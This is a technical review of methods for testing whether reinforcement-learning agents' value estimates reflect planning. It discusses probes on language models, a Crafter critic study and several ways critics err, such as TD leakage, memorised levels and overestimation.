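If o is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, O_h is the probability of the event at step h. A researcher could use this to estimate when the corridor agent will pick up the key and when it will open the door. The method learns the total outcome over each horizon, from one step up to a chosen limit. It then gets the outcome at a single step by subtracting the previous horizon's total from the total for the horizon ending at that step.

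Ruggeri and colleagues tried this on a simulated taxi that can run out of fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would most likely pick up its passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish the trip at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and pick up the passenger at about step 18. A value estimate alone would not show this change of route.

Each of six events had its own predictor, which looked 30 steps ahead and took 5 million steps to train, ten times as many as the policy itself. The taxi's world is small enough to calculate the true probabilities, and the mean squared errors against these were all below 0.001. But the largest single errors, averaged over ten runs, ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 for actions the policy would choose and reached 0.78 for other actions. An error that large could reverse the explanation of a decision, so the low average errors are not enough reason to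 trust every prediction. These predictors were lookup tables, and neural networks might be less accurate.

Like an ordinary value estimate, neither decomposition shows that the agent worked out the sequence before acting.

### Agents without a critic

Some agents, including many language models, have no critic from which to read values. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The reward often comes only at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without discounting, the value of a state is then the probability that the model will answer correctly from there.

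Proximal Policy Optimization trains a critic to estimate value. GRPO, a common alternative, has no critic and instead generates a group of responses to the same prompt, using their average return as the value of the starting state (*GRPO-λ*, 2025). According to *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), GRPO omits the critic to avoid the computation needed to learn a separate value model.

The group average estimates value only at the prompt, but rollouts can also estimate it further into a response. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) stop a response at each paragraph break, generate several continuations and use the proportion of correct ones as the value. This gives a curve of value against distance from the final answer and doesn't require a critic.

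Rollouts measure how well the model will do, but not whether its activations contain an estimate of this. To find out, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts the return from the network's hidden activations. The simplest kind is linear:

$$\hat{v} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b$$

Here **h** is the list of activations, and training sets the weights **w** and the constant b.

In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) use a linear probe instead of a critic during training. Its inputs are activations from the prompt and one response, plus measures of the model's uncertainty about the tokens it produced. The target is the average reward of the other responses to that prompt, so the probe can't succeed just by detecting whether this response is correct. Across several models and types of task, the probe was competitive with a separate critic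 as large as the language model, and often more accurate. The comparison somewhat favoured the probe because it had information about the response that the critic lacked.

They scored both against averages of eight rollouts, which are fairly rough. For a prompt that the model answers correctly half the time, the standard error is about 0.18. They also kept retraining the probe as the policy changed, and its accuracy held steady. A probe trained once on an early policy could go out of date.

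Xu and colleagues trained a small neural network as a probe to predict value from a layer's activations. It was only moderately accurate at the prompt. At the end of the response, in most cases, it gave a correct answer a higher value than a wrong one in over 80% of random pairs, where chance is 50%. Less than 1% of a layer's activations predicted value about as well as the whole layer.

Probes can find value-like information even in a network that was never trained on rewards. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) studies robot policies trained only to imitate demonstrations. Linear probes on these policies predicted a discounted measure of eventual success, which rises toward the end of a successful attempt and is zero throughout a failed one. For one policy, the probe explained 74% of the variation in this measure on new attempts at familiar tasks.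 But general-purpose image networks that had never controlled a robot reached 67% to 69%, and a random projection reached 56%. Much of the signal seems to come from what is visible in the scene, which a probe can extract whether or not the policy estimates its chance of success.

Time is a possible confounder here too, since a robot late in an attempt is often closer to success. Zhang and colleagues controlled for this by comparing pairs of states from the same task and the same time step. The probe ordered about 92% of these pairs correctly, and randomly swapping the labels reduced its accuracy to chance. Matching the time steps rules out elapsed time as the explanation, but not visible progress, because at the same step one robot may have a firm grip on a plate that another has dropped.

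Probes on game-playing agents have had similar difficulties. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports probes that predict the critic's output, but suggests that their predictions probably reflect the number of squares the agent is going to step on, which almost fully determines the value. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for value in Pong-playing agents without using value labels. One player's gain in Pong is the other's loss, so they looked for a probe whose outputs for the two players' views add up to zero. They found value in the critic, but in the policy network the probe detected which side the ball was on and where it was heading. They could find value in the policy network only with a probe trained on the critic's outputs. The work was exploratory and did not measure the probes' accuracy against real returns.

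Controls help separate what the network represents from what the probe learns. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which probes for a hidden state of the environment, compares its probes with a baseline that always guesses the most common answer, and uses a control task to check for artefacts of the probe. It then changes the activations along the direction the probe found and compares the effect on the agent's action with the effect of an equally large change in a random direction. The same intervention could test whether a policy uses the information that a value probe decodes.

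Xu and colleagues tried a cruder intervention on a language model that scored 75.2% on a set of mathematics problems. When they zeroed the 1% of a layer's activations that mattered most to the value probe, accuracy fell to 20.3% on average across four layers. Zeroing a random 1% left it at 74.6%. The model's factual recall hardly changed, so the damage was not completely general. But they caution that the chosen activations may overlap with unusually large ones, and removing those could disrupt the model's reasoning even if they were unrelated to value.

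## What an agent in the game Crafter values

Naderi and colleagues measured how a critic in Crafter responds to tools, to the things those tools are for, and to the agent's own needs. Useful items usually lowered the value estimate, which is awkward for the simple value test.

### The game and the agent

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter to test many abilities in a single environment. The player starts in the middle of a map of 64 by 64 squares, with grassland, lakes, mountains and caves, and sees only the nearest squares. The player has up to nine points each of health, food, water and energy. Food, water and energy run down over time, and health starts to fall when any of them reaches zero. The episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

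The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a stone sword and defeating a zombie. Each gives a reward of 1, but only the first time the player completes it in an episode. The player also loses 0.1 reward for each point of health lost and gains 0.1 for each point regained.

Many achievements depend on earlier ones. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which the player makes from wood, coal and iron while standing near a table and a furnace. Mining iron requires a stone pickaxe, and mining stone requires a wooden one. Each tool makes later rewards reachable, as the key in the corridor does, but it also gives its own reward when the player first makes it.

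Naderi and colleagues used Craftax-Classic, a rewrite of the game that runs about 250 times faster (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024, *Craftax*). Their agent receives 1,345 numbers describing the visible squares, the inventory and the player's condition, rather than an image. The numbers don't include the achievements the agent has already earned, and it has no memory, so it can only infer them from what it sees and carries.

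The tests used 10,000 new episodes, about 9.4 million steps in all, recorded with the network frozen at 10 billion training steps. The agent collected a diamond in 35.0% of these episodes. In training records from around the same point, it earned most achievements in over 90% of episodes but ate a ripe plant in only 20%. By 100 billion steps the ripe plant figure had risen to 53%, so the tested agent was still getting better at the hardest tasks.

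### Why useful items lower the value

In the episode that Naderi and colleagues plot, the value estimate starts high and falls as the agent earns achievements. By step 300 the agent has earned almost everything except the diamond, and the estimate is close to zero. It rises briefly when the agent finds a diamond around step 610.

The Bellman equation accounts for the fall. If the agent is certain to earn a reward of 1 on its next action, then

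$$V(\text{before}) = 1 + \gamma V(\text{after})$$

If γ is 0.99 and the value is 5 just before the agent collects a reward of 1, the value afterwards is 4/0.99, or about 4.04. The value drops by nearly 1 each time the agent collects a one-time reward, unless doing so also makes other rewards much easier to reach.

To test whether the critic relied on the inventory, Naderi and colleagues took a state with an empty inventory and added wood, a wooden pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe, one after another. The critic's value estimate generally fell. They then took two observations from each of the 10,000 episodes, one from 20% of the way through and one from 80%, and swapped their inventories, leaving the map, the creatures and the player's condition unchanged. In 8,906 episodes (89.06%), both observations got a lower estimate with the late inventory than with the early one. Random estimates would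 give this result in a quarter of episodes.

Under the game's rules, the inventory is a good record of the rewards the agent has already earned. An agent with a stone pickaxe must have collected wood, placed a table, made a wooden pickaxe, collected stone and made the stone pickaxe, so five of the 22 rewards can no longer be earned. For an agent with an iron pickaxe, that number is at least nine. The iron pickaxe adds only the ability to mine diamonds, which is worth a single reward that this agent gets in about a third of episodes.

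So an accurate critic can still give lower values to states with better tools. Someone who applied the bare value test here would wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't foresee what pickaxes are for.

Editing the inventory also separates holding an item from having earned the achievements that lead to it, which always go together in normal play. If the agent were given a stone pickaxe at the start of an episode, with no achievements marked as earned, its prospects would improve, since it could mine iron straight away and all 22 rewards would still be available. The critic's estimate would probably fall, because in training an agent with a stone pickaxe had always earned the five rewards already. A planner with a perfect model of the rules could make the same mistake if it had only this observation to go on, so the fall in value is not evidence for or against planning. An agent that remembered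 its achievements would rely less on the inventory as a record of them, so swapping inventories should affect its critic less.

### Diamonds, iron and ripe plants

Naderi and colleagues ran three further tests of whether the critic distinguishes a target the agent can use from one it can't. Each test used the state just before the agent first collected the target in an episode, so the reward was one action away.

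The tests for diamonds and iron used the four versions described earlier, and the critic passed if its highest value estimate was for the version with both. The test for plants changed a ripe plant into an unripe one, and the critic passed if its estimate fell.

| Target | Required tool | States | Passed | Success rate (95% interval) | Random outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Iron pickaxe | 3,483 | 3,330 | 95.61% (94.92–96.27%) | 25% |
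| Iron | Stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 5,757 | 87.67% (86.87–88.46%) | 25% |
| Ripe plant | None | 1,883 | 1,870 | 99.31% (98.94–99.63%) | 50% |

The plant test has the highest success rate but is the weakest evidence that the critic has learned a rule. Eating a ripe plant requires no tool, so a critic that merely associated the look of a ripe plant with reward would pass. The size of the effect is more informative. The estimate fell by 0.652 on average when the plant became unripe. In the source code that Hafner (2021) released for the original game, a plant takes about 300 steps to ripen. At a γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 that comes 300 steps later is worth about 0.05, so the value should drop by about 0.95 if the agent has to wait for a new plant to ripen, and by less if the unripe plant is older. An average drop of 0.652 is believable, although only rollouts could confirm it.

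The diamond test is harder than the 25% baseline suggests. Removing the iron pickaxe makes the agent appear to be at an earlier stage, with more rewards still to come, which raises the value estimate. The version with both the diamond and the pickaxe gets the highest estimate only if the immediate reward outweighs this effect.

A critic that adds up separate values, like critic A earlier, could still pass. The inventory results make this less likely. If the pickaxe lowers the estimate when no diamond is in view and raises it when one is, the interaction must be positive. But the swaps changed all twelve inventory entries at once, so they don't isolate the effect of an iron pickaxe. The average values of the four versions, rather than a success rate alone, would settle the matter.

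The inventory effect may also explain why iron did worse than diamond. Without the stone pickaxe, the critic may be counting on a future reward for making one. The two groups of states differ in other ways, however, as Naderi and colleagues point out. Leaving out states in which the agent could make another pickaxe removed only 21 diamond states but 3,281 iron states, a third of those they would otherwise have used. (Their conclusion mentions coal rather than iron, but they tested iron, and in Hafner's code coal requires only a wooden pickaxe.)

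Stone did not fit the pattern. Mining it requires a wooden pickaxe, yet the critic typically gave a state with stone and a wooden pickaxe a lower value than the same state without the pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the method, because stone is so common that the inventory effect dominates. That is plausible, and an accurate critic might well produce the same ordering. But the test is too lenient if a pass counts as evidence that the critic has learned a rule and a failure doesn't count against it. It would be fairer to work out the correct ordering first, using rollouts in which the simulator's record of achievements matches the edited inventory. Reporting the interaction effect would also help.

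They also ran the tests on checkpoints from throughout training. Results for early checkpoints were noisy, and success rates rose once the agent began collecting the target regularly. This is expected, because an accurate critic gives no value to items the agent doesn't yet use. The curves therefore show when diamonds became part of the agent's usual return, which may not be when the network learned the rule.

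### Water and food

For water, Naderi and colleagues used 9,473 states from exactly five steps before the agent's water level rose, all with water in view. For food, they used 9,692 states from five steps before the agent ate a cow. They set health to 2 or 9 and the water or food level to 0 or 9, and they either kept the water or cows in view or removed them. This gave eight versions of each state. What the resource adds to the value at health h and level r is

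$$\Delta(h, r) = V(h, r, \text{present}) - V(h, r, \text{absent})$$

The critic passed if Δ(2, 0), the figure for an agent with low health and an empty level, was positive and larger than Δ in the other three conditions. Random outputs would pass about 23% of the time.

| Comparison | Water | Cows |
|---|---|---|
| Δ(2, 0) is positive | 94.46% | 99.49% |
| Δ(2, 0) is larger than Δ(2, 9) | 98.47% | 99.82% |
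| Δ(2, 0) is larger than Δ(9, 0) | 85.63% | 83.53% |
| Full test | 82.25% | 83.24% |

The critic almost always gave water more value when the agent was thirsty. It was less consistent about health, which accounts for most of the failures on the full test.

A confound makes the thirst result hard to interpret. Drinking and eating a cow are both among the 22 achievements, so the first drink in an episode gives a reward of 1. Naderi and colleagues used the first suitable state in each episode, which will often come just before the first drink. The agent may already have drunk, though, because in Hafner's code a drink at a full water level earns the achievement without raising the level. If the agent hasn't yet drunk, the achievement alone makes the water worth about 0.96, with the reward five actions away, compared with 0.1 for a point of health.

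The achievement probably adds different amounts to the value of water in the four conditions, so it doesn't cancel out when they are compared. The water level drops by one about every 21 steps, so an agent that has been playing for a while and still has a full level must have drunk recently and already received the reward for its first drink. An agent with an empty level may never have drunk. The critic could therefore value water more when the level is empty because a reward of 1 may still be available, even if it has learned nothing about thirst and health. The same goes for cows.

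The comparison between low and full health is less affected by this problem, since the water level is zero in both cases. Its result also fits the game's rules. In the original code, a player with no water loses a point of health about every 16 steps, which leaves about 32 steps to live at health 2 and about 144 at health 9. Water therefore does more to protect future rewards at health 2. The comparison is still imperfect, because low health is itself a sign that the agent has gone a long time without drinking.

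Repeating the test on agents that already carry iron tools would remove most of the confound, because nearly all of them will have eaten and drunk by then. But these agents also have fewer rewards left to lose by dying, so even an accurate critic's value estimates should depend less on their health.

Even with the confound, the results show that the critic doesn't give water a fixed value. A critic that added up separate values for visible water, thirst and health would have the same Δ in every condition and would fail. The need-dependent results are therefore better evidence of conditional structure than the diamond result, despite their lower success rates. They also come from five steps before the event instead of one.

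### Walking into lava

The agent ended 69.0% of the evaluation episodes by walking into lava. It did so in 78.0% of episodes in which it had collected a diamond and 64.2% of the rest. Just before it stepped in, its value estimate was negative in 71.84% of cases. At least one of food, water and energy was at 2 or below in 99.2% of these cases, but health was still full in 57.2%.

The rewards largely explain this. According to Naderi and colleagues, lava in Craftax-Classic ends the episode without any penalty, whereas starving carries a penalty of 0.1 for every point of health lost. Because of discounting, losing a point of health and regaining it later is also a net loss. If the agent regains the point 26 steps later, the total is −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁶, or about −0.02. Once the remaining achievements are out of reach, the highest return available may be zero, which the agent can get by walking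 into lava.

Lava works differently in the original game. In Hafner's code, it sets health to zero and the player loses reward for every health point lost, so stepping in at full health reduces the reward by 0.9. The documentation of EnvPool, a software library for running such games, lists death and lava as separate endings in the Classic version, which fits the account in the study. Matthews and colleagues describe how their rewrite differs from Crafter in its creatures and map generation but don't mention lava. The agent's most striking behaviour may therefore depend on how the rewrite handles lava.

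Naderi and colleagues suggest that the agent recognised its coming decline and chose to avoid it. Ordinary actor-critic training could produce the same behaviour without the agent predicting its decline. Suppose the critic's estimate for a hungry agent is −0.1 and the agent happens to step into lava. The return is 0, which is 0.1 better than the estimate, so the update makes that action more likely in similar states. After enough repetitions, hungry agents walk into lava out of habit. They also call states with negative values "depressed", but a negative value means only that estimated future losses exceed estimated future rewards.

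In a second experiment, the researchers trained a new agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, including in lava. This agent stopped ending episodes in lava and did significantly better at collecting diamonds and eating plants. This is good evidence that the original rewards caused the lava deaths.

The improvement on the harder tasks is more difficult to attribute. The new agent's learning rate fell steadily to zero over 10 billion steps. The original agent's schedule ran for 100 billion, so at its 10-billion-step checkpoint the rate was still 90% of its starting value. Matthews and colleagues found that scores in the full Craftax game rose faster towards the end of training and attributed this to the learning-rate schedule. If the comparison used the 10-billion-step checkpoint, some of the gain could have come from the schedule. Living longer presumably helped too, since a plant takes a long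 time to ripen.

### Does the critic contain a world model?

On new maps, the critic's estimates depended on several of the conditions that make a reward available, so it had learned more than an association between diamonds and reward. This finding is narrower than Naderi and colleagues' conclusion that the critic has an implicit world model.

But a model of the dynamics would also cover how the world changes. For example, when the player mines a diamond, its square turns into a path the player can walk on. The critic can pass the diamond test without representing this change, as long as its estimate reflects the reward that follows when an agent with an iron pickaxe faces a diamond.

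The agent had many chances to learn that directly. Between 1 billion and 10 billion training steps, the share of episodes in which it mined a diamond rose from about 15% to 30%. If those episodes were about as long as the evaluation episodes, the agent mined more than a million diamonds in that period. A cached value for having a diamond and an iron pickaxe together would be enough to pass the test.

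When the reward is one action away, the critic also doesn't have to work out a route or combine intermediate steps. A harder test would put the diamond on the far side of a strip of water. In Crafter, a player can cross water by placing a stone on it and then mining the stone, which leaves a path. If the agent does build such crossings, the diamond should be worth more to it when it has both stone and an iron pickaxe than when it has only the pickaxe. If the critic got this right for layouts that were rare in training, it would be less likely to be relying on a simple stored combination.

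All of the success rates also come from one training seed, and the agent with the death penalty used the same seed. Another run might produce a critic that relies less on the inventory or gets the iron test wrong more often.

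## When the value estimate itself is wrong

A value test assumes that the critic's estimate is close to the return the agent can expect, but the estimate is often wrong. Some errors, such as a constant added to every state's value, do little harm. Others produce patterns that a researcher might mistake for planning, such as a value that rises long before the reward or a positive value for an unrewarded item.

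### Value that leaks through walls

A neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so its value estimates can be wrong where nearly identical inputs have very different values, as on the two sides of a wall. Penedones and colleagues studied this in a simulated space of 400 by 300 units. The network's only input is the agent's coordinates. The agent takes steps of 20 units in random directions, cannot cross walls, and gets a reward of 30 in small circular zones. One map is an S-shaped corridor with two reward zones, another is U-shaped, and a third has two closed rooms, with a reward zone only in the lower one.

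They trained networks on 100 recorded trajectories, either by Monte Carlo regression or by TD, and compared the results with the average return of 1,000 simulated trajectories from each point on a grid. In the map with two rooms, the correct value everywhere in the upper room is zero, because the agent can never leave it. Monte Carlo regression made errors only close to the wall, but TD's errors spread from there well into the upper room. The lower room's values were also too low, which suggests that the upper room's zeros spread into it. In the S-shaped map, TD gave too much value to the middle corridor, which has reward zones beyond the walls on both sides.

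The difference comes from the training targets. Monte Carlo regression uses returns, which are always zero in the upper room. TD relies on the estimate for the next state, so an estimate that is too high beside the wall raises the estimates one step away, which then raise those two steps away.

Penedones and colleagues calculate how far the error travels in a simplified case. Number the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, with the wall at 0. From any other position the agent moves one step away from the wall with probability p, or one step towards it with probability q = 1 − p, where p is below 0.5. There are no rewards, so every correct value is zero, but the network's estimate at position 0 is stuck at α. TD stops changing the other estimates once each equals the discounted average of its neighbours:

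$$v_s = \gamma\,(p\,v_{s+1} + q\,v_{s-1})$$

Substituting v_s = r^s and dividing by r^(s−1) gives a quadratic equation:

$$p\gamma r^2 - r + q\gamma = 0$$

The larger solution is above 1, so the estimates would grow without limit as the agent moved away from the wall. TD cannot produce that from bounded starting estimates. That leaves the smaller solution, and since the estimate at position 0 is α,

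$$v_s = \alpha r^s, \qquad r = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 4pq\gamma^2}}{2p\gamma}$$

With p = 0.4 and q = 0.6, these are the fractions of the original error that remain:

| Steps from the wall | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.995 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.91 |

A discount factor close to 1 therefore lets errors travel much further.

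The result can look like foresight. Suppose a key lies against the wall in the upper room, with the reward zone just behind the wall. The estimate rises smoothly as the agent approaches the key, although the key is useless. Removing the key from the observation would expose this mistake, because the estimate would barely change. Removing it helps less if the network confuses a key the agent can reach with one it can only see. A better check is to leave the key in place, open and close a gap in the wall, and compare the change in the estimate with the change in returns from rollouts. The researcher can also train a second value network on the frozen agent's episodes by Monte Carlo regression. If the second network doesn't assign the same high value near the key, TD had probably spread it there.

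Penedones and colleagues confirmed the cause by transforming the coordinates of the S-shaped map so that points on opposite sides of a wall were far apart. The TD estimates became much sharper and more accurate. Designing this transformation required knowing where the walls were. Transformations learned from the trajectories helped less.

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) found in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that networks trained by TD on tasks with frequent rewards generalised less between states than untrained networks did. An update for one state had little effect on others, much as in a lookup table. Leakage between similar inputs may therefore be weaker in these larger networks than in the small ones that saw only coordinates. But weak generalisation creates a different problem for counterfactual edits, because the estimate for an edited observation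 may depend little on what the network learned from similar observations.

Their mathematical analysis also suggests that TD is slow to remove errors shared by many connected states. When values are stored in a table, an error that is the same everywhere shrinks at a rate of 1 − γ, compared with 1 for Monte Carlo regression, so at a γ of 0.99 it lasts a hundred times as long. A shared error cancels out when a researcher compares two versions of the same state, but not when they compare two rooms and only one has the error.

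### Critics that memorise how long a level lasts

A critic can also predict the return by recognising a particular level and recalling how long it takes to finish. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels. They trained agents on 200 fixed levels of each game and tested them on new ones.

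Their main example comes from Ninja, where the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a goal to its right. Two levels start with the same arrangement of platform and bombs, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. The trained agent finishes the first in 24 steps and the second in 50. At the γ of 0.999 used in training, the correct starting values are about 9.77 and 9.52 before any rescaling of rewards. The agent can't see the end of the level from the start, so nothing relevant in the first image distinguishes the two. The critic still gave the shorter level a higher value, possibly by associating the black background with a shorter wait for the reward.

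After training on 200 levels, the critic's estimate also rose almost in a straight line over an episode, as the correct value does when γ is close to 1. This pattern disappeared after training on 10,000 levels. In Ninja and two other games, training on more levels also made the estimates for the first images of different levels more similar. In most of the games, agents trained on more levels scored better on new levels even though their critics fitted the training returns less well.

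The straight line is easy to mistake for evidence of planning, because the value estimate starts rising dozens of steps before the goal comes into view and agrees with rollouts on the training levels.

Testing on new levels is the most direct check. Another is to change only the background, which should leave the value the same. Raileanu and Fergus made ten extra versions of each of 1,000 Procgen observations this way and measured how much the networks' outputs changed. A researcher can also compare estimates across levels that look alike at the start but differ in length. If the estimates track the lengths, they must depend on some feature of the particular level.

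Raileanu and Fergus proposed separate networks for the policy and the value, so that the critic's memorised features would not harm the policy. The policy network also learned to predict the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Across the 16 games, the average score on new levels was 62% higher than the standard agent's, and about 64% higher with a further change that discouraged the policy network from tracking time. The separate critic still showed the straight line. With this design, a critic that has memorised the levels can accompany a policy that generalises fairly well, so the critic's value curve is an even weaker guide to how the agent chooses actions.

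### Tracing an estimate to objects on the screen

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of each level. The coin is the only reward, so the value estimate is the discounted probability of finishing the level. Researchers found memorised time in this game in a different way, by looking for the parts of the image that changed the value estimate. Their main agent had no memory, trained for about 2 billion steps on newly generated levels, and failed about one level in 200.

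Their method, integrated gradients, divides the estimate among the activations of a hidden layer. Let **a** be the list of activations and F the rest of the network, from that layer to the value. The attribution is

$$\mathbf{a} \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(u\,\mathbf{a})\,du$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The method raises all the activations together from zero to their actual levels, averages the slope of F along the way, and multiplies each activation by its average slope. The results add up to F(**a**) − F(0), so they account for the whole difference from a network with that layer switched off.

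Using only the final slope can miss an important activation. Suppose the value rises from 0 to 1 as an activation rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for higher activations. At an activation of 3, the slope is zero, so multiplying slope by activation gives the activation no credit. The average slope from 0 to 3 is 1/3, and multiplying this by 3 gives the correct credit of 1.

The researchers then used non-negative matrix factorisation to group the attributions into a few features. They looked at the images that activated each feature most strongly and matched features to coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left or right.

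To check these labels, they edited the network's weights so that later layers no longer received a chosen feature. If **v** is the feature's direction in activation space, the edit multiplies the activations by

$$P = I - \frac{\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^{\mathsf{T}}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert^2}$$

which removes the part of the activations along **v** and keeps the rest. They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded the cause of every failure:

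| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The failures rose mostly where the labels predicted. Enemies can turn around, which may explain the increase for those moving right. The network must also have had other ways to detect buzzsaws, because making them invisible to the original agent raised the buzzsaw failures to 32.20%. The edited layer feeds both the policy and the value estimate, so the check shows that the policy depends on these features too, but not that the value estimates are correct.

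Some of the critic's value estimates were wrong. The researchers found errors by searching for steps where things went much better or worse than the critic had predicted. In one case, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background. In another, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% when the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent itself, crouching in front of a mottled background. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

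On a value curve, the false coin would look like the agent finding a way to the reward. A researcher with access to the simulator can check whether the object highlighted by the attribution exists, and can erase the suspected shape to see if the jump in value disappears. Averaging over many episodes also reduces the effect of rare mistakes like this one, but not of systematic ones.

Attribution cannot easily separate the effects of features that always occur together. Coins and long walls, for example, both appear at the ends of levels. If reaching the end should raise the value by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 for each feature, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The attributions would differ, but the estimates would be almost equally good in normal play. Only tests on altered levels, such as ones where the coin is somewhere else, can show which weighting the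 network uses.

When the researchers trained an agent on only 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly through the episode, and the attributions pointed to irrelevant background objects. In two training runs, these agents finished over 99.9% of their training levels but only 62% and 64% of new ones. With 100,000 training levels, both figures were above 99%. Two researchers also rated what share of each network's features made sense, giving 4% to 53% for the agents trained on 100 levels and 70% to 96% for those trained on 100,000. These ratings were subjective, and the raters could have recognised the agents with few training levels by their smooth value curves. The drop in performance on new levels is stronger evidence of memorisation because it does not depend on anyone's judgement.

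### Critics that match their targets but not the returns

Even without leaks or memorised levels, a critic can do well on its training objective and still be inaccurate. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested two common actor-critic methods on simulated walking and hopping robots. The critics closely matched their training targets on held-out state-action pairs, but their estimates differed from the true values by about 50%.

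This is possible because the targets are partly the critic's own earlier estimates, and they depend more on those estimates the longer a reward is delayed. One of the two methods used λ = 0.95 for the walking robot. At that setting, a reward that comes after 50 further steps enters the target with only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of its proper weight, and the earlier estimates supply the rest. If those estimates are wrong, a new critic can match the target almost perfectly and reproduce the error.

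The error against the returns was also small on the training pairs, so a researcher who checked the critic only on those pairs would have missed the problem.

The agents learned well despite these critics. Without any baseline to subtract from the returns, their rewards were almost ten times lower, so even a poor critic helped training greatly. An agent's skill is therefore weak evidence that its critic is accurate. A more accurate critic would still have been better, because the true values reduced the noise in the policy updates much further. Marchesini and Amato (2023) later reported in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* that critics get stuck in poor solutions. They searched slightly altered copies of the critic for one that fit better, which gave policies with higher returns.

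The effect of a 50% error on a value test depends on how the error is distributed. If every estimate is half the correct value, the key's square still ranks above an equally distant square without a key. But suppose the agent never uses the key, so the correct value is 0.4 with or without it. Errors of 50% in opposite directions would give estimates of 0.6 and 0.2, and the key would appear to triple the value. Repeating the edit with several critics trained separately for the same frozen policy would show whether the difference is stable. Rollouts with and without the key could then be used to check whether the policy's returns actually differ.

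### Overestimation in Q-learning

Q-learning trains action values instead of state values, and its targets have a bias of their own. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, gives the target as

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s', a')$$

where Q̂ is an earlier or slowly updated copy of the network. Taking the maximum favours whichever action the network happens to overestimate.

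Suppose three actions all have a true value of 0.5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.4, independently of the others. The estimates are right on average, but their maximum averages 0.575, because it is 0.6 unless all three are low, which happens one time in eight. The next update adds this excess of 0.075, discounted, to the value estimate for the previous state. If the same thing happened at every step of a long task with γ at 0.9, the excess would build up to 0.675, which is more than the true value. In a real network the errors are not independent or constant, and the bias is smaller when one action is clearly best, so the size of the bias has to be measured.

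The bias can make a useless tool look valuable. In the example, the maximum averages 0.55 with two actions and 0.594 with five. If picking up a tool gives the agent three extra actions, none better than the original two, the state with the tool gets a higher value only because the maximum is taken over more estimates, each with its own error. A critic trained on a fixed policy's own transitions, as in the Crafter study, avoids the bias because it doesn't take this maximum.

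To reduce the bias, designers can use one network to choose the best next action and another, with different errors, to estimate its value. A researcher testing a finished agent can do the same with two separately trained networks. If taking the maximum inflated a tool's apparent value, that value should shrink in this test. Rollouts provide a check that does not depend on either network.

### Critics for language models

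Critics for language models have been especially unreliable at judging individual steps of reasoning. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested critics trained alongside models that solve mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it computed reference values from 256 continuations generated at each reasoning step. Few of the critic's estimates were within 0.05 of the reference at first, and this share rose to only 65% over training. The critic gave high values to some steps from which the model almost never succeeded, and low values to some very promising ones.

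Kazemnejad and colleagues also generated five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, its accuracy was close to the 20% expected by chance. Noise in the reference values cannot explain this, because averaging a few separate continuations identified the best step with high accuracy. The critic's errors also grew as the reasoning went on. They suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memory, while later steps vary more.

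These critics looked well trained by a standard measure. Their explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that the estimates account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9. An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model solves half the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that gives 0.95 to every step of an easy problem and 0.05 to every step of a hard one has an explained variance of 0.81. But its estimates don't distinguish good steps from bad ones within the same problem, as a value test requires.

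Replacing the critic with nine continuations per step, while keeping the rest of the training method the same, raised test accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model matched the standard method's best result in about two-thirds of the time, even though each training step took up to twice as long.

Work from 2026 still finds this problem. *Hista and Numca* (2026) compares critics' value estimates with large-scale sampling in several areas of reasoning and finds that the estimates regularly collapse to a simple baseline. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) describes a related failure, value flattening, in which the critic gives similar values to all parts of a response. This occurs in language models and in a small artificial environment, and worsens as the number of possible states grows.

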